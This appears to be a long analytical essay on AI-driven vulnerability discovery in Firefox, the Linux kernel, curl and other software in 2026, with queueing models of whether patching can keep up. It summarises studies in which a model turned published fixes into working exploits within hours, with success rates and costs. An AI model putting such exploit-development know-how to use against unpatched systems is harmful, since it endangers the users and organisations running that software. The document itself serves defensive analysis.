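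Some of these flaws had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years. The 15-year-old one was in the code for captions on groups of form fields, and triggering it required carefully combining rare conditions in distant parts of the browser. Another could be triggered by a very short test page with a table of more than 65,535 rows, yet fuzzers had missed it for years. So Mythos Preview found both the simple flaws that Chauvin has in mind and some complex ones.

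Many of the flaws that Mozilla described were sandbox escapes, which fuzzers are bad at finding. Firefox displays web pages in a restricted process, called a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over that process needs another flaw to reach the rest of the browser. However, the models repeatedly tried and failed to escape by tampering with the template objects from which JavaScript builds other objects, a method human researchers had used in earlier years. Mozilla had since frozen those templates by default. This redesign blocked a whole family of attacks, which fixing the reported flaws one by one would not have done.

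Attackers could not necessarily have used all 180 high-severity flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rates a flaw high when a test produces certain kinds of memory error, without checking whether anyone can build an exploit. An attacker also usually needs to combine several flaws to take over a computer.

Mozilla advised anyone who builds software to start searching for bugs now with whatever model they have, because they will find some and will be ready when better models arrive. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's April announcement, which said that many other teams were now feeling the same "vertigo". In May, Mozilla wrote that it hadn't "bottomed on all the latent bugs" in Firefox, and its system was still searching only the files and functions that engineers or automatic signals had picked out.

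Mozilla credits the rise from 22 flaws to 271 both to the switch from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and to the search system it built in between, so the rise doesn't measure the model's improvement alone. Mozilla says Opus 4.6 had already found an "impressive amount" with that system before Mythos Preview replaced it. The 271 were among 423 bugs fixed in April. Outsiders reported 41 of the others, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, in roughly equal parts with Mythos Preview (fixed in releases other than Firefox 150), with other models in the same system, and with older techniques such as fuzzing.

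### Firefox since April

Mozilla has released eleven major versions since Firefox 150. The table shows how many CVEs each one fixed, where a count is available. For comparison, it also includes two versions from before the AI searches.

| Version | Release date | Weeks since previous version | CVEs fixed | Separate bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 9 December 2025 | 4 | 13 | – |
| 147 | 13 January 2026 | 5 | 16 | – |
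| 150 | 21 April | 4 | 41 | about 354 |
| 151 | 19 May | 4 | – | – |
| 152 | 16 June | 4 | 42 | – |
| 153 | 21 July | 5 | 63 | 60, plus three groups |
| 154 | 18 August | 4 | 58 | 54, plus four groups |
| 155 to 158 | 1 September to 13 October | 2 each | – | – |
| 159 | 27 October | 2 | 167 | about 167 |
| 160 | 10 November | 2 | 99 | about 99 |
| 161 | 24 November | 2 | 110 | about 110 |

The counts up to Firefox 152 are from four bulletins by the Czech security firm Cybersecurity Help: *SB2025120939* (2025), *SB2026011359* (2026), *SB2026042145* (2026) and *SB2026061653* (2026). The counts for 153 and 154 are totals of the entries in Mozilla's (2026) advisories. The count for 159 is from Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). The counts for 160 and 161 are from the Japanese software site 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026) and *Mozilla、「Firefox 161」を正式リリース* (2026).

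The stack.watch page *Mozilla Firefox Open source web browser* lists between 121 and 190 Firefox CVEs for each year from 2019 to 2025, and 929 for 2026 up to the release of Firefox 160. Subtracting the CVEs from versions with known counts leaves about 440 for the year's seven other major versions and all the small updates, so those seven had at most about 63 each on average.

Firefox 159 fixed fewer than half as many bugs as Firefox 150, even though it fixed four times as many CVEs. The two comparisons differ because Mozilla used to group the bugs its own staff found and give each group a single CVE. Three of the CVEs in Firefox 150 covered groups of 154, 55 and 107 bugs, so that version fixed about 354 bugs in all. Mozilla's September advisory for Firefox 155 still contained such groups. By early November, Mozilla had started to publish a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug found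 by its staff, because it expected the CVE rules to change, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026).

Firefox 159 also covered half as much time as Firefox 150, because Mozilla moved to a faster release cycle in September. Firefox 150 fixed about 89 bugs per week and Firefox 159 about 84. The change between these two releases can therefore appear as a fourfold rise, a fall by half, or almost no change, depending on how the fixes are counted.

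Firefox 160 and 161 were lower, at 50 and 55 bugs a week. The last three versions average 63, about 30% below Firefox 150 and about ten times the rate of 2025. The fall from the April peak is only weak evidence that Firefox is running out of vulnerabilities. Firefox 150 contained the results of Mozilla's first large scan with a new model, so some drop was likely even if plenty of flaws remained. The three autumn figures also differ from one another by as much as the fall, and nobody outside Mozilla knows whether it was searching harder in November than in April.

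People outside Mozilla reported most of the flaws listed separately in the July and August advisories, at about 12 a week, up from fewer than ten a week in April. Mozilla credits five of those in the August advisory to Amy Burnett of OpenAI. If the spring search had removed most of what outsiders could find, their reports should have fallen. But more people may have been looking, and with better tools.

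### Old flaws or new ones

Programmers kept changing Firefox during these months, so a flaw fixed in November may not have existed in April. Flaws introduced since then are not evidence of how thorough the spring search was. The advisories help show how old a flaw is, because Mozilla also maintains long-support versions of Firefox, which get security fixes but few other changes. A flaw that needs fixing in one of these versions was almost certainly in the code when Mozilla created that version.

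In August, Mozilla fixed a group of bugs that its staff had found and that were also in the long-support version from July 2023. The July advisory had a similar group. Mozilla's spring search had therefore missed some old flaws that its staff found within four months. Stack.watch individually lists 49 of the Firefox 160 fixes, and 27 of those flaws were also in the long-support version from July 2026. The other 22 may be newer, or Mozilla may have decided they did not matter for the older version. Either way, new code alone cannot explain the autumn's numbers.

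These figures allow a rough test of Chauvin's estimate:

- **Found in spring.** Mozilla fixed about 550 security bugs from February to April. If two-thirds were of high severity, as among the 271, that makes about 370.
- **Left over, if the estimate is right.** If those 370 were 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the browser, between about 90 and 160 remained.
- **Found in autumn.** Firefox 159 fixed 108 high-severity flaws. If Firefox 160 and 161 had the same proportion, the three versions fixed about 240.
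- **Old ones among them.** If 27 in 49 of these were already in the July code, about 130 of them were old.

So six weeks of autumn releases may account for most of the flaws that the estimate leaves to be found. The July and August versions add 33 high-severity flaws that Mozilla listed separately and six groups of flaws that it rated high, and the other summer and autumn versions add more. The estimate of 70% to 80% looks too high for Firefox.

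The test is far from conclusive. Some flaws in the July code may have entered after April. On a looser reading of the estimate, the 70% to 80% also includes flaws that people had fixed in earlier years, so many more could remain. Chauvin also makes exceptions for race conditions, where a flaw appears only if two operations happen in an unlucky order, and for most cases of a program using memory that it has already released. By that account Firefox is an unfavourable case, because such errors are common in browsers. They account for five of the twelve flaws that Mozilla chose to describe in May.

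### The Linux kernel

In June the *Washington Post* reported that Mythos had found 479 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Yan Shoshitaishvili, an associate professor at Arizona State University, and a group of undergraduates tried to match that number with older models. WeLiveSecurity, a blog run by the security company ESET, summarises the results from Shoshitaishvili's keynote at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference.

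| Method | Kernel flaws found |
|---|---|
| Mythos, as reported in June | 479 |
| Earlier GPT models | about 300 |
| Three GPT models with a workflow similar to that used with Mythos | about 600 |
| The same models, also trained on the properties of known vulnerabilities | about 1,000 |

The team attributed its initial shortfall to the workflow around Mythos, meaning how the system divides up the search and checks what the model reports. The team's total doubled with a similar workflow, then rose by another two-thirds with the extra training. Mythos's total of 479 is over 50% more than the team's initial 300 and less than half its final 1,000, but neither comparison isolates the model, because the workflow, the training and presumably the amount of computing differed too.

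The results cast doubt on Chauvin's estimate. If Mythos had found 70% to 80% of the kernel's flaws, the total would be only about 600 to 680. The Arizona State team reported about 1,000. If those were all real and distinct, at least 520 of them were not among the 479 that Mythos found. Older models had already found more flaws than Mythos did, so the prediction that no later model would find more also looks doubtful.

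The estimate could still be right, because it covers only severe flaws. Even if all 479 were severe, it allows at most about 205 more, so it holds only if fewer than two in five of the team's additional flaws were severe. That is plausible for the kernel, whose developers treat almost any bug as a possible security problem. WeLiveSecurity doesn't give the flaws' severity, and it is unclear how many of them the kernel's maintainers have confirmed. The team found flaws faster than it could report them because it wanted to include a detailed analysis and a proposed fix with each one.

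The two totals also can't simply be added, because the searches may have found some of the same flaws. Together they found between 1,000 flaws, if the team rediscovered everything that Mythos had found, and nearly 1,500, if there was no overlap. The searches may also have covered different code. The kernel has tens of millions of lines, much of it drivers for particular devices, and two teams can easily spend months on different parts of it. If they did, the extra flaws do not contradict an estimate about the code that Mythos reviewed.

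Discoveries of flaws in the kernel show no sign of falling. Each time the Arizona State team improved its method, it found more flaws than its previous total, and TechSpot's figures also show no decline in the number of CVEs that kernel developers fix per release. The team went from 300 flaws to 1,000 mostly by using its models better, which complicates the idea that each better model finds a deeper layer of flaws.

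### curl, OpenBSD and Chrome

The best evidence that a program can run short of findable flaws comes from curl, where Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer, quoted by Epoch AI, saw "no evidence" that Mythos found issues of a "higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that earlier AI scanners had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Chauvin's view predicts this result when well-searched code is searched again, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every stronger model finds many new vulnerabilities.

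The result still does not show how many flaws curl has. If Mythos Preview can find half of those that remain, about two were left before it started. If it can find only one in a hundred, there were about a hundred. Because the model found so little, we can tell that the flaws the tools of spring 2026 could find were almost gone. That is a real decline, though a later model could find more. The scanners also had a realistic chance of covering all of curl, because it is much smaller than a browser or an operating system.

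Vulnerability discoveries in OpenBSD were already declining before AI. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw there, which proves that people had not found everything, but we can't tell from this whether few or many flaws remain after the model's search. Finding out would require searching the same code again and recording the results. Any further decline in discoveries due to AI is not yet measurable.

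The same is true of Chrome. According to a Security NEXT headline, an update in late October fixed 52 vulnerabilities, four of them critical. Firefox 159 fixed 167 in the same week. This doesn't mean Chrome has fewer flaws, because software makers don't have to assign CVEs to flaws their own staff find, as Braun and Kerschbaumer point out. Mozilla notes that some browser makers assign none to such flaws. Severity labels also differ, so a critical flaw in Chrome might count as high in Firefox. Mozilla sees no technical difference between the two levels and reserves "critical" for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using.

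### Totals for many programs at once

Project Glasswing has found thousands of vulnerabilities across all the programs it has searched, but this total is less useful as evidence about depletion than the results for single programs. A project that keeps adding unsearched programs can keep finding many vulnerabilities even while the programs it has already searched are running out of them.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's Daybreak programme added funding for these searches, which is another reason not to attribute the rise in CVEs to better models alone. Figures for the latest months are also incomplete when they first appear, because the catalogue takes time to record flaws. An apparent drop in the most recent month may therefore disappear as more records are added.

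The CVE counts for Microsoft's monthly releases have the same problems. WeLiveSecurity gives 169 CVEs for April, 118 for May, 571 for June and 622 for July, and by November the monthly total had reached 1,093. Only 208 of June's 571 were Microsoft's own, so the rise from May to June was either almost fivefold or less than twofold, depending on which CVEs are counted. The totals show no sign of falling, but they cover many products, so they could rise even if the most searched product had almost no vulnerabilities left.

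A flaw's severity can also change after it has been counted. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit, and they used this to decide which minor bugs to fix. A program with no severe flaws left by the usual ratings may therefore still have enough minor ones for an attacker with a good model to combine into a serious exploit. This weakens any estimate that counts only severe flaws, including Chauvin's.

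### A deeper layer or a wider search

The results for curl and Firefox differ sharply, although people had examined both for decades. Incomplete coverage of Firefox explains the difference better than a deeper layer of hard-to-find flaws, which should have appeared in curl too. Firefox has tens of millions of lines of code, and in May Mozilla was still running its models only on selected files. Later searches could therefore find old flaws in files that the first search skipped, even if the models had not improved. The same could be true of the kernel.

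Chance adds to this effect. A language model does not follow the same path each time, so a flaw it misses in one run may turn up in the next. If a model has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw in each independent run, the chance of finding it at least once is 66% in three runs and 97% in ten. A team that has searched a set of files with three runs and later pays for ten will find many "new" flaws in them, and these will look like a deeper layer.

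Extra effort alone does not seem enough to find some flaws. The part of Firefox that compiles web programs had been fuzzed heavily, yet the models still found a flaw there that might have let an attacker read and change the browser's memory. More fuzzing of the same kind was unlikely to find it. The step from one language model to the next may be smaller than the step from fuzzing to language models, since the older models at Arizona State overtook Mythos once they had a better workflow.

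WeLiveSecurity expects discovery to peak and then decline as AI works through the old software, after which further finds would depend on better models, though it concedes that this may be misplaced optimism. The results so far fit that pattern for curl, but Firefox is at best just past its peak, and the kernel shows no visible peak yet. Chauvin's figure of 70% to 80% may well be right for files that Mythos Preview searched thoroughly, but it is probably too high for Firefox as a whole. For the kernel, it holds only if most of the extra flaws found by the Arizona State team turn out to be minor, duplicated, false or in code that Mythos never examined.

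## Can fixing keep up with finding?

Every flaw found makes work for other people, and that work can pile up before each step, from checking the report to installing the fix. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, therefore suits the question well.

Suppose that a team can fix 50 flaws a week and receives $a$ reports a week, and that both the arrivals and the time per fix vary at random around their averages. The average number of reports waiting or in work is then

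$$\frac{a}{50-a}$$

With 40 reports a week, an average of 4 are unfixed at any time, and the average report takes about 17 hours from arrival to fix. With 49 a week, an average of 49 are unfixed, and the average report takes a week. The team has enough capacity on average in both cases, but a queue forms because reports arrive in clumps and the team can't use a quiet week to fix flaws that nobody has reported yet.

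With 80 reports a week the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by 30 every week. After ten weeks 300 reports are waiting, and a new one waits six weeks. If arrivals then fall to 30 a week, the backlog shrinks by 20 a week and takes 15 weeks to clear. At 45 a week it would take 60 weeks, and at 55 the backlog would keep growing.

### A surge or a lasting overload

Arrivals should fall again if AI is mainly working through old flaws. In the model from *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, searchers find a share $\lambda$ of the latent flaws each week, programmers add $\eta$, and the stock rests at $\eta/\lambda$. If a new tool makes discovery $k$ times as effective, the number of flaws found per week after $t$ weeks is

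$$\eta\left[1+(k-1)e^{-k\lambda t}\right]$$

The discovery rate jumps to $k$ times its old value and then falls back to $\eta$. However good the tool is, people cannot keep finding flaws faster than programmers add them.

The surge can still last a long time. If software contains 3,000 undiscovered flaws and gains 30 more each week, a tool that raises the share found each week from 1% to 4% initially increases reports from 30 to 120 a week. For a team that can fix 50 a week, reports exceed capacity for 38 weeks and leave a backlog of about 1,000 flaws. The team then needs another 73 weeks to clear it. A backlog that lasts two years could therefore still come from a temporary surge.

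An overload can become permanent if programmers add flaws faster than a team can fix them. In the first section's example, programmers added 1,200 flaws a year and searchers found only 800. A team able to fix 1,000 a year would have kept up with those 800. Once a better tool raises discoveries to 1,200 a year, the same team falls another 200 behind every year. This is a small example of the never-stable account, because the team seemed to have enough capacity only while a third of the new flaws went unnoticed. Tools that keep improving could have a similar effect by starting a new surge of discoveries before the team has cleared the last one.

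### When attackers and defenders speed up together

Neither calculation includes attackers. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds them. In its model, a flaw leaves the queue when defenders patch it or attackers first exploit it. Defenders patch at a fixed total rate, while the rate of exploitation rises in proportion to the number of open flaws, because having more of them attracts more attempts.

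In the paper's numerical example, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch 2.5. Yun and colleagues then multiply the arrival, patching and exploitation rates by four, to represent AI that helps everyone equally. The number of open flaws follows exactly the same distribution as before, but exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. The effect is like playing a film at four times the speed. If AI speeds up only the attackers and the arrival of flaws, exploits rise to 13.23 and the average number of open flaws nearly doubles. (These exploit rates look too low, since five arrivals and at most 2.5 patches must leave at least 2.5 exploits. The fourfold rise doesn't depend on them.)

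So software security can be stable, in the sense that the backlog stays at the same level, while people suffer four times as many attacks a year.

Yun and colleagues also fitted a more general queue to 4,410 flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found in 260 open-source projects from 2016 to 2024. Very long repair times were much more common than in the simple random model. They prove that this gives the backlog a long memory, meaning that a surge can affect it well after arrivals return to normal. The clearing times worked out above are therefore probably too short. In a replay of the same data, a program that learned when to apply repair effort cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% with the same total effort. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, can't shift their hours so freely.

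Six months later, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their model each flaw attracts its own crowd of attackers. Every active attacker draws in others, then exploits the flaw and leaves. The crowd grows at a rate $\kappa$, the rate at which an attacker attracts others minus the rate at which one exploits and leaves. Defenders discover each flaw at rate $\delta$ and can patch $\mu$ flaws per unit of time, while $\gamma$ new ones appear. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

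$$\kappa < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa < \mu-\gamma$$

The second condition compares the attackers with the spare patching capacity, which sets the waiting time as $50-a$ did above. If either condition fails, the number of exploits for an open flaw grows faster than the chance that the flaw is still open shrinks. Most flaws would still attract few exploits, but the rare ones that stay open very long would attract so many that the average number per flaw has no limit.

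Cosandal and colleagues start with a system that meets both conditions, then double each side's capabilities. The first two rows of the table show their result. The other two rows come from putting different assumptions into their formula.

| What doubles | Attacker growth | Discovery rate | Spare patching | Exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attraction of attackers, discovery, patching | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | unlimited |
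| The same, plus the speed of exploitation | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| Everything, including the creation of flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

The last row reproduces the April result of 34 exploits per flaw, with twice as many flaws per unit of time, so the two papers don't conflict. Yun and colleagues speed up everything, while Cosandal and colleagues hold fixed the rate at which flaws are created and the speed at which each attacker exploits one. Holding the creation rate fixed helps the defenders. The risk becomes unlimited because the speed of exploitation is fixed, so attackers arrive faster but stay as long as before, and go on attracting others.

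Neither assumption about that speed is obviously right. AI makes exploits faster to write, but an attacker who has automated the work has little reason to leave after one success. The "unlimited" result also assumes that the crowd of attackers can grow forever. When Cosandal and colleagues let attackers lose interest over time, the expected number of attackers stays finite.

Even under the original assumptions, the defenders fail only because they put far more of their doubled capacity into patching than into discovery. The paper proves that, for a fixed total, defenders do best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity. With both at 0.85, each flaw would face only about 3.8 exploits, far fewer than before AI. More generally, the slower of the two defensive steps decides the outcome. This lesson is more useful than the example, in which discovery is slower, because in 2026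 the slower step seems to be repair.

### Overloaded triage and connected systems

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, the June model, examines how a backlog affects an organisation. If every discovery needs a fix, the queue is stable in the short run when $k\lambda U < \mu$, where $U$ is the latent stock and $\mu$ the number of fixes per week. With the numbers used above (a stock of 3,000 and 50 fixes a week), any tool more than 1.67 times as effective as the old one causes an overload at first. For the queue to be stable in the long run, average arrivals must stay below average capacity, which limits how fast programmers can add flaws.

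Overload also makes triage worse. Triage is the work of deciding which reports are real and which to fix first. If $L$ is the number of arrivals divided by the number the team can assess, the model sets the quality of triage at

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+s(L-1)}$$

whenever $L$ is above 1, with $s$ for how badly the team copes with overload. At $s=1$, twice as many reports as the team can assess halve the quality, and the model then doubles the exposure from each unfixed flaw.

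This matters because good triage could make a large backlog fairly harmless. Suppose 20 of the 80 weekly reports in the opening example are serious and the team always fixes those first. On average, fewer than one serious report is waiting or being fixed at any time, even while the total backlog grows by 30 a week. If the team can't tell which 20 are serious, the serious reports wait with the rest.

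The model's other addition is that a break-in can spread from one system to the next. As in an epidemic, an intrusion dies out if defenders clean up each compromised system before it compromises, on average, one more. The precise condition is

$$c\,\rho(M) < r$$

where $r$ is the rate of cleaning up and $c$ the general ease of spreading. The matrix $M$ lists how strongly each system exposes each other one, and $\rho(M)$, its largest eigenvalue, measures how much the whole network amplifies an intrusion. A bigger backlog raises the entries of $M$, so a network can cross the threshold without any new connections. Segmentation, which means restricting what connected systems can do to each other, lowers them.

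The simulations follow 260 invented systems over 70 time steps. More effective discovery led to larger backlogs and faster compromise. The table shows three responses in simulations where discovery is eight times as effective and a few hubs connect to many other systems. The risk score weights each compromised system by its importance.

| Response | Backlog per system | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
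| Double the remediation capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 |
| Weaken the links by 60% | 0.883 | 0.828 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 |

In the paper's results, faster remediation limits the spread more than segmentation does, although according to its abstract segmentation can do more in such networks. This is probably because a system with a backlog of 0.33 instead of 0.88 is less than half as susceptible in this model, which slows the spread almost as much as weaker links do and also makes the first break-in less likely. All the parameters are invented, so the ranking could easily change in a real company.

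### How many reported flaws get fixed

The best public record of a backlog of reported flaws comes from Anthropic's searches of open-source software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, estimates that Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, some fixes had probably gone out without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. Several told the company they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

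Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but most of the 530 had no fix yet, so the average presumably covers mainly the flaws that were quickest to fix.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found it "weird" that so few flaws had fixes and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic's dashboard is now detailed enough to check the first of the three reasons. Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. Both cover flaws of every severity.

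| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| No known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between May and November, the share of reports with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week over that period and learned of about 23 fixes a week. By November, the 90 days had long passed for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes were for those early reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them, so the early date of the May update cannot have been the main reason so few had been fixed.

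The true backlog is still smaller than 4,458 for the other two reasons. Anthropic misses some fixes, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those will be false alarms. Other reports describe real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. But the backlog would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion.

The reports average about seven per project across 680 projects, and Anthropic is only one of many senders. Before anyone can begin a fix, the project has to answer several questions about each report. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, lists some of them: whether the bug is real, whether an attacker can reach it, whether someone has already reported it, and whether it falls outside what the project tries to protect against. In one batch that VulnCheck describes, only one of five reports was a confirmed vulnerability.

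A backlog also forms before reports reach maintainers. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside firms that Anthropic pays had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94% of those valid, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. It says it lacked the capacity to report many of the rest. If maintainers fixed flaws faster, they would mostly receive more reports.

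### The race after a fix comes out

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly a model can exploit that information. They gave Mythos Preview 18 changes that repaired flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. For 14 of the flaws, it built a test that crashed the unrepaired version, and it turned eight of those crashes into exploits that run an attacker's code. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. In this sample, repairs appeared in Mozilla's public source code a median of 19 days before users received them, so the first exploit would have been ready 18 days before the repaired version of Firefox came out.

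For Windows, the model had no source code and worked from the compiled program before and after the repair, a reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public notice. It crashed the machine using 18 of 21 flaws, at a total cost of about $2,200, and got full control using eight, at about $2,000 each. The Stack's figure of 18 exploits, used in the earlier calculation about N-days, was therefore a count of crashes. At a rate of eight in 21, an attacker with this model could fully exploit about 181 of the user's 475 unpatched N-days, rather than 407.

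These were favourable conditions for an attacker. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox around it, and an attacker can use the Windows flaws only if they can already run a program on the machine. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real campaign also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Still, defenders used to get much of their time to patch from how long it took attackers to write an exploit. In a 2020 review by Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took attackers a month or more to exploit. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that Xiao and colleagues consider fast, usually takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart on day 11. That schedule leaves no gap if the exploit appears after a month. If the exploit is ready on the first day, the same schedule leaves some machines open to attack for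 ten days.

Many organisations are much slower than that. Xiao and colleagues say business software usually takes many weeks or months to update, and industrial controllers and medical devices may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance window. Deciding what to install first has also become harder. The model produced a crash for 13 of the 14 Windows flaws that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited. A company that delayed updates because of those ratings would have been relying on estimates of what human experts could do.

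### The PHP and Java emergencies

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind perhaps 70% of websites, meant that everybody using it had to patch at the same time. Both flaws let a stranger run code on a web server, and both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Calif found them in August through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one of the two, according to *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026).

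The companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret for at least seven weeks, until the fixes were ready on 21 October. The Linux kernel's developers allow only seven days. Krazit writes that the companies almost succeeded, but that the process broke down at the end. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon had logged an attempted exploit on 17 October, four days before the release, but could not tell whether it would have worked. The attempt might have come from a leak, an independent discovery or a mistaken guess.

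Many site owners shut their sites down in advance rather than leave them exposed between the announcement and their own update. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Fixing the flaws interrupted service even where every update worked perfectly.

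Calif followed up in November with Java4Shell, a flaw in Java that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. In Greig's *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (2026), the company says one of its researchers took an hour to find the flaw with AI and two more to write a working exploit, for less than $200. Calif says about 90% of Fortune 500 companies run Java. There was no universal exploit, since each affected program may need different steps. Calif withheld its exploits for particular products to give people time to upgrade.

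One researcher found the flaw in three hours, but installing the fix, which Oracle released on 17 November, was a much larger job for IT departments around the world. The fix came in an update with 652 security patches for Oracle's products, according to *Oracle's 652 Security Patches Target Java, Critical Flaws* (Cerrudo, 2026). *Kritisk sårbarhet i Oracle Java* (CERT-SE, 2026), a notice from the Swedish government's security team, lists seven other versions of Java with the same flaw, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Red Hat, and warns that the flaw may affect products with Java built in. Before installing the fix, a company had to find out where it was running Java.

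### Outages from rushed patches

*Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists a series of failures that disrupted daily life in the United States and beyond in the six days up to Oracle's fix. Microsoft's email failed on Thursday 12 November, and the next day the American aviation authority stopped departures across the country. On Monday, customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and United Airlines delayed flights. On Tuesday, Apple's online services and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down.

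Officials said that the outages were not a coordinated attack, and attention turned to patches. The evidence that patches were responsible is strongest for the NSA and bank outages. Forlini reports in *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked both to botched patches, and the *Washington Sun* reported that the NSA and bank chief executives had told Congress the same thing. The official explanations for the other outages included a network upgrade, a router and a software release, any of which might have involved a security fix. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, saw no indication that the outages were related. Oracle's Java fix can't have caused the earlier ones, because it came out only on the Tuesday.

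*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the causes of the outages are unclear, but that rushed patching is likely a major factor. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive quoted in the article, says emergency patches are risky because they change the components that everything else depends on and are often installed within hours, without the full cycle of tests.

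More fixes would cause more failures, even if companies took as much care with each one. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If each fix had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one breakage in a month would be about 6% with 60 fixes and about 70% with 1,200. (The rate is invented, and vendors bundle many fixes into one update, so the real numbers will differ.) To keep the old level of reliability, companies would have to make each fix about 20 times safer while installing it faster.

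Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the rise in discovery and patching is a "bell curve" that should come down once companies have dealt with the underlying problems. He is describing the temporary surge in the first calculation. The outages are equally consistent with that surge and with a lasting overload, since both begin the same way.

### How far automated fixing has raised capacity

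The same models that find flaws can write repairs. Anthropic reported in May that companies using its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7 in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, some 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers later fixed the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic says the companies were faster largely because they were repairing their own code, whereas an open-source report usually has to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

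The 2,100 patches are good evidence that automated fixing works on a large scale. They don't show how much it has raised capacity, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flaws the companies would have fixed anyway, how long people spent reviewing the patches, or how many patches they later had to undo.

Large vendors' patch counts give a rougher indication. A Palo Alto Networks release in the spring contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft's total in November was nearly 20 times that of a year before. No company keeps that many engineers idle, so both must have increased their capacity to write fixes several times over, through some mix of automation, new staff and people moved from other work. Several of Anthropic's partners said in May that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The richest companies may therefore be writing fixes roughly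 as fast as they find bugs.

No comparable figures exist for testing and installing fixes, and much of that work still seems to depend on people. By October, Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed. As vendors release fixes faster, the backlog moves from them to customers such as the bank.

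## Have attacks and losses risen with the number of known vulnerabilities?

An unpatched flaw causes a break-in only if an attacker uses it. One way to write a year's losses from software flaws is

$$L = N \times s \times v \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of vulnerabilities that people disclose, $s$ the share that attackers exploit, $v$ the average number of victims of each exploited flaw and $c$ the average loss per victim. In 2026 $N$ more than doubled. Losses doubled with it only if the product of the other three stayed the same, and those depend mostly on what attackers do.

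### The rise in disclosures

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU, a public tally, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

Growth sped up during the year. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. These figures are from its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as cited in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). For September, DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) gives 15,074, more than three times the figure for September 2025. DefectDojo, which sells vulnerability management software, took its counts from the US government's database. Its counts imply about 12,700 disclosures in August, 2,000 more than Google's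 figure, so the size of a monthly rise depends somewhat on whose counts are used.

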